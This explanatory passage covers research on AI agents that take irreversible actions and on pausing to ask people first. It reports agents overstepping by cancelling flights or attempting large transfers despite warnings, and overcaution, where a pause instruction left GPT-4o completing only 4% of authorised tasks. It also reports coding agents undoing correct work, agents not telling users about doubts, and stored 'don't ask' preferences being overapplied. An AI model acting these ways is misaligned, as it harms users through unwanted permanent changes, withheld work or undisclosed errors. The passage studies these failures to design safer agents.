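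The person who resets the agent also labels its recent states as reversible or irreversible. This takes few labels, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person can find where a 1,000-step recording became irreversible with about ten labels, by checking the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. In a maze task, around 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

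The labels also correct the error that Q-learning makes in the stairwell example from the second check. For any step into an irreversible state, Xie and colleagues replace the usual target with

(lowest reward − penalty) / (1 − γ)

With a lowest reward of 0, a penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is −1. One update then lowers the entry for stepping forward from 10 to 4.5, instead of to 9.5.

On two tasks with a simulated arm, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. But the agent usually requests a reset after something has gone wrong, which may be acceptable when it has dropped a mug but not when it has crashed a helicopter. Xie and colleagues also warn that if the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the network may misclassify them as reversible, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long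 time before it requests help.

### Do language-model agents pause?

Language-model agents now book flights, delete files and send payments, often for people who aren't watching. Their general knowledge is usually enough to recognize that a deletion may be permanent, but they may not use it before acting.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting evidence, that makes it wrong to proceed in one of them. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right.

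The best model got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but stopped in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Failure to see the problem doesn't explain most of these mistakes, since in tasks where the warning appeared partway through, 74% of failures came after the agent had received it.

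Newer models do better if their tools give them a reason to pause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named customer's reservation. When two reservations matched the name, the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

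| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others might match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One reservation, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

The newest models always opened the second record when the search counted it. But no model could do well in the last row. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one reservation exists or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases until it asks the user. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the same reasoning as the two-world argument.

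A better search tool can keep agents from changing the wrong customer's account. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully.

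### Enforcing a pause

A designer can tell an agent to stop before risky actions, but the agent may then stop too often. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested such an instruction on seven models. With the instruction, GPT-4o blocked 83% of hazardous actions, up from 53%. But the share of properly authorised tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4%, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

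A separate program that checks each action in advance worked better. It makes sure that no required information is missing and that the agent has confirmed the current state of the system. Another language model then judges whether the user has approved that particular action. Across the seven models, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of authorised ones. The second range is rough because the test had only 24 authorised tasks.

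The instruction itself made GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models both safer and more useful. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found a similar result with coding agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes. The agents often responded by undoing correct work. A written rule that required evidence reduced this over-correction by about two-thirds. A program that held back destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced it by about 72%.

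### Labelling tools by what they can undo

A program that enforces pauses needs to know which actions deserve one. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
- *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse.
- *Compensable* actions allow a partial repair. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or send a correction after an email.
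- *Irreversible* actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, allow no acceptable repair.

They point out that a better model can't unsend an email, so the remedy is to change the tools or delay the irreversible step. For instance, a delete command could move files to a bin for 30 days, just as the shelf caught falling objects.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) label 536 tools on a five-level scale, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. More than half of the tools that change something are in R4. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

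These judgements are difficult even for people. Sufi, working with an AI assistant, reviewed 148 of the labels and agreed with only 75. In most of the other cases, he rated the tool as harder to undo than its label indicated. Restoring the earlier state can also cause new damage. If a colleague adds a paragraph to a file after an agent edits it, restoring the agent's saved copy deletes that paragraph.

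The labels didn't reduce the number of interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent and compared their system with a rule that asks before every action that changes something. In runs without an attack, each would have asked about 1.6 times per run. Their system caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse this way, while the rule caught 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

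### When the person is slow, wrong or tired of questions

In the model by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. But a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while a person takes two seconds to respond. The agent therefore needs a safe way to wait, such as slowing down early, and must recognise the unfamiliar situation while it can still wait safely.

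The guarantee can hold even when a mentor makes a fatal mistake. If a mentor gives a fatal answer once in 10,000 answers and the agent asks 32,000 questions, the agent has about a 96% chance of receiving at least one. The agent's regret can still be small, because a mentor who made every decision alone would probably have failed even sooner.

People may also approve requests without reading them, or tell the agent to stop asking. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user who wants to delete a file of notes replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent saves a note that this user prefers quick action without confirmation, and may then apply that preference to a later request to cancel an appointment, where a mistake could make someone lose their place. A designer can reduce this risk by limiting each permission to the action it was given for.

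Even when an action can be undone, the agent needs to tell the user what happened, because a user who doesn't know about a possible mistake is unlikely to undo it in time. When Zhao and colleagues made the actions in their test reversible, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that went ahead even though the search had counted a second record, 11 mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of those cases.

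If nobody answers its question, an agent can often do everything except the irreversible step. It can write an email without sending it, or check that a new flight is available before cancelling the old one. Sometimes waiting is irreversible too, as when a patient is getting worse and the surgeon can't be reached. The agent then has to compare the likely results of acting and waiting, with no guarantee that it will choose correctly.
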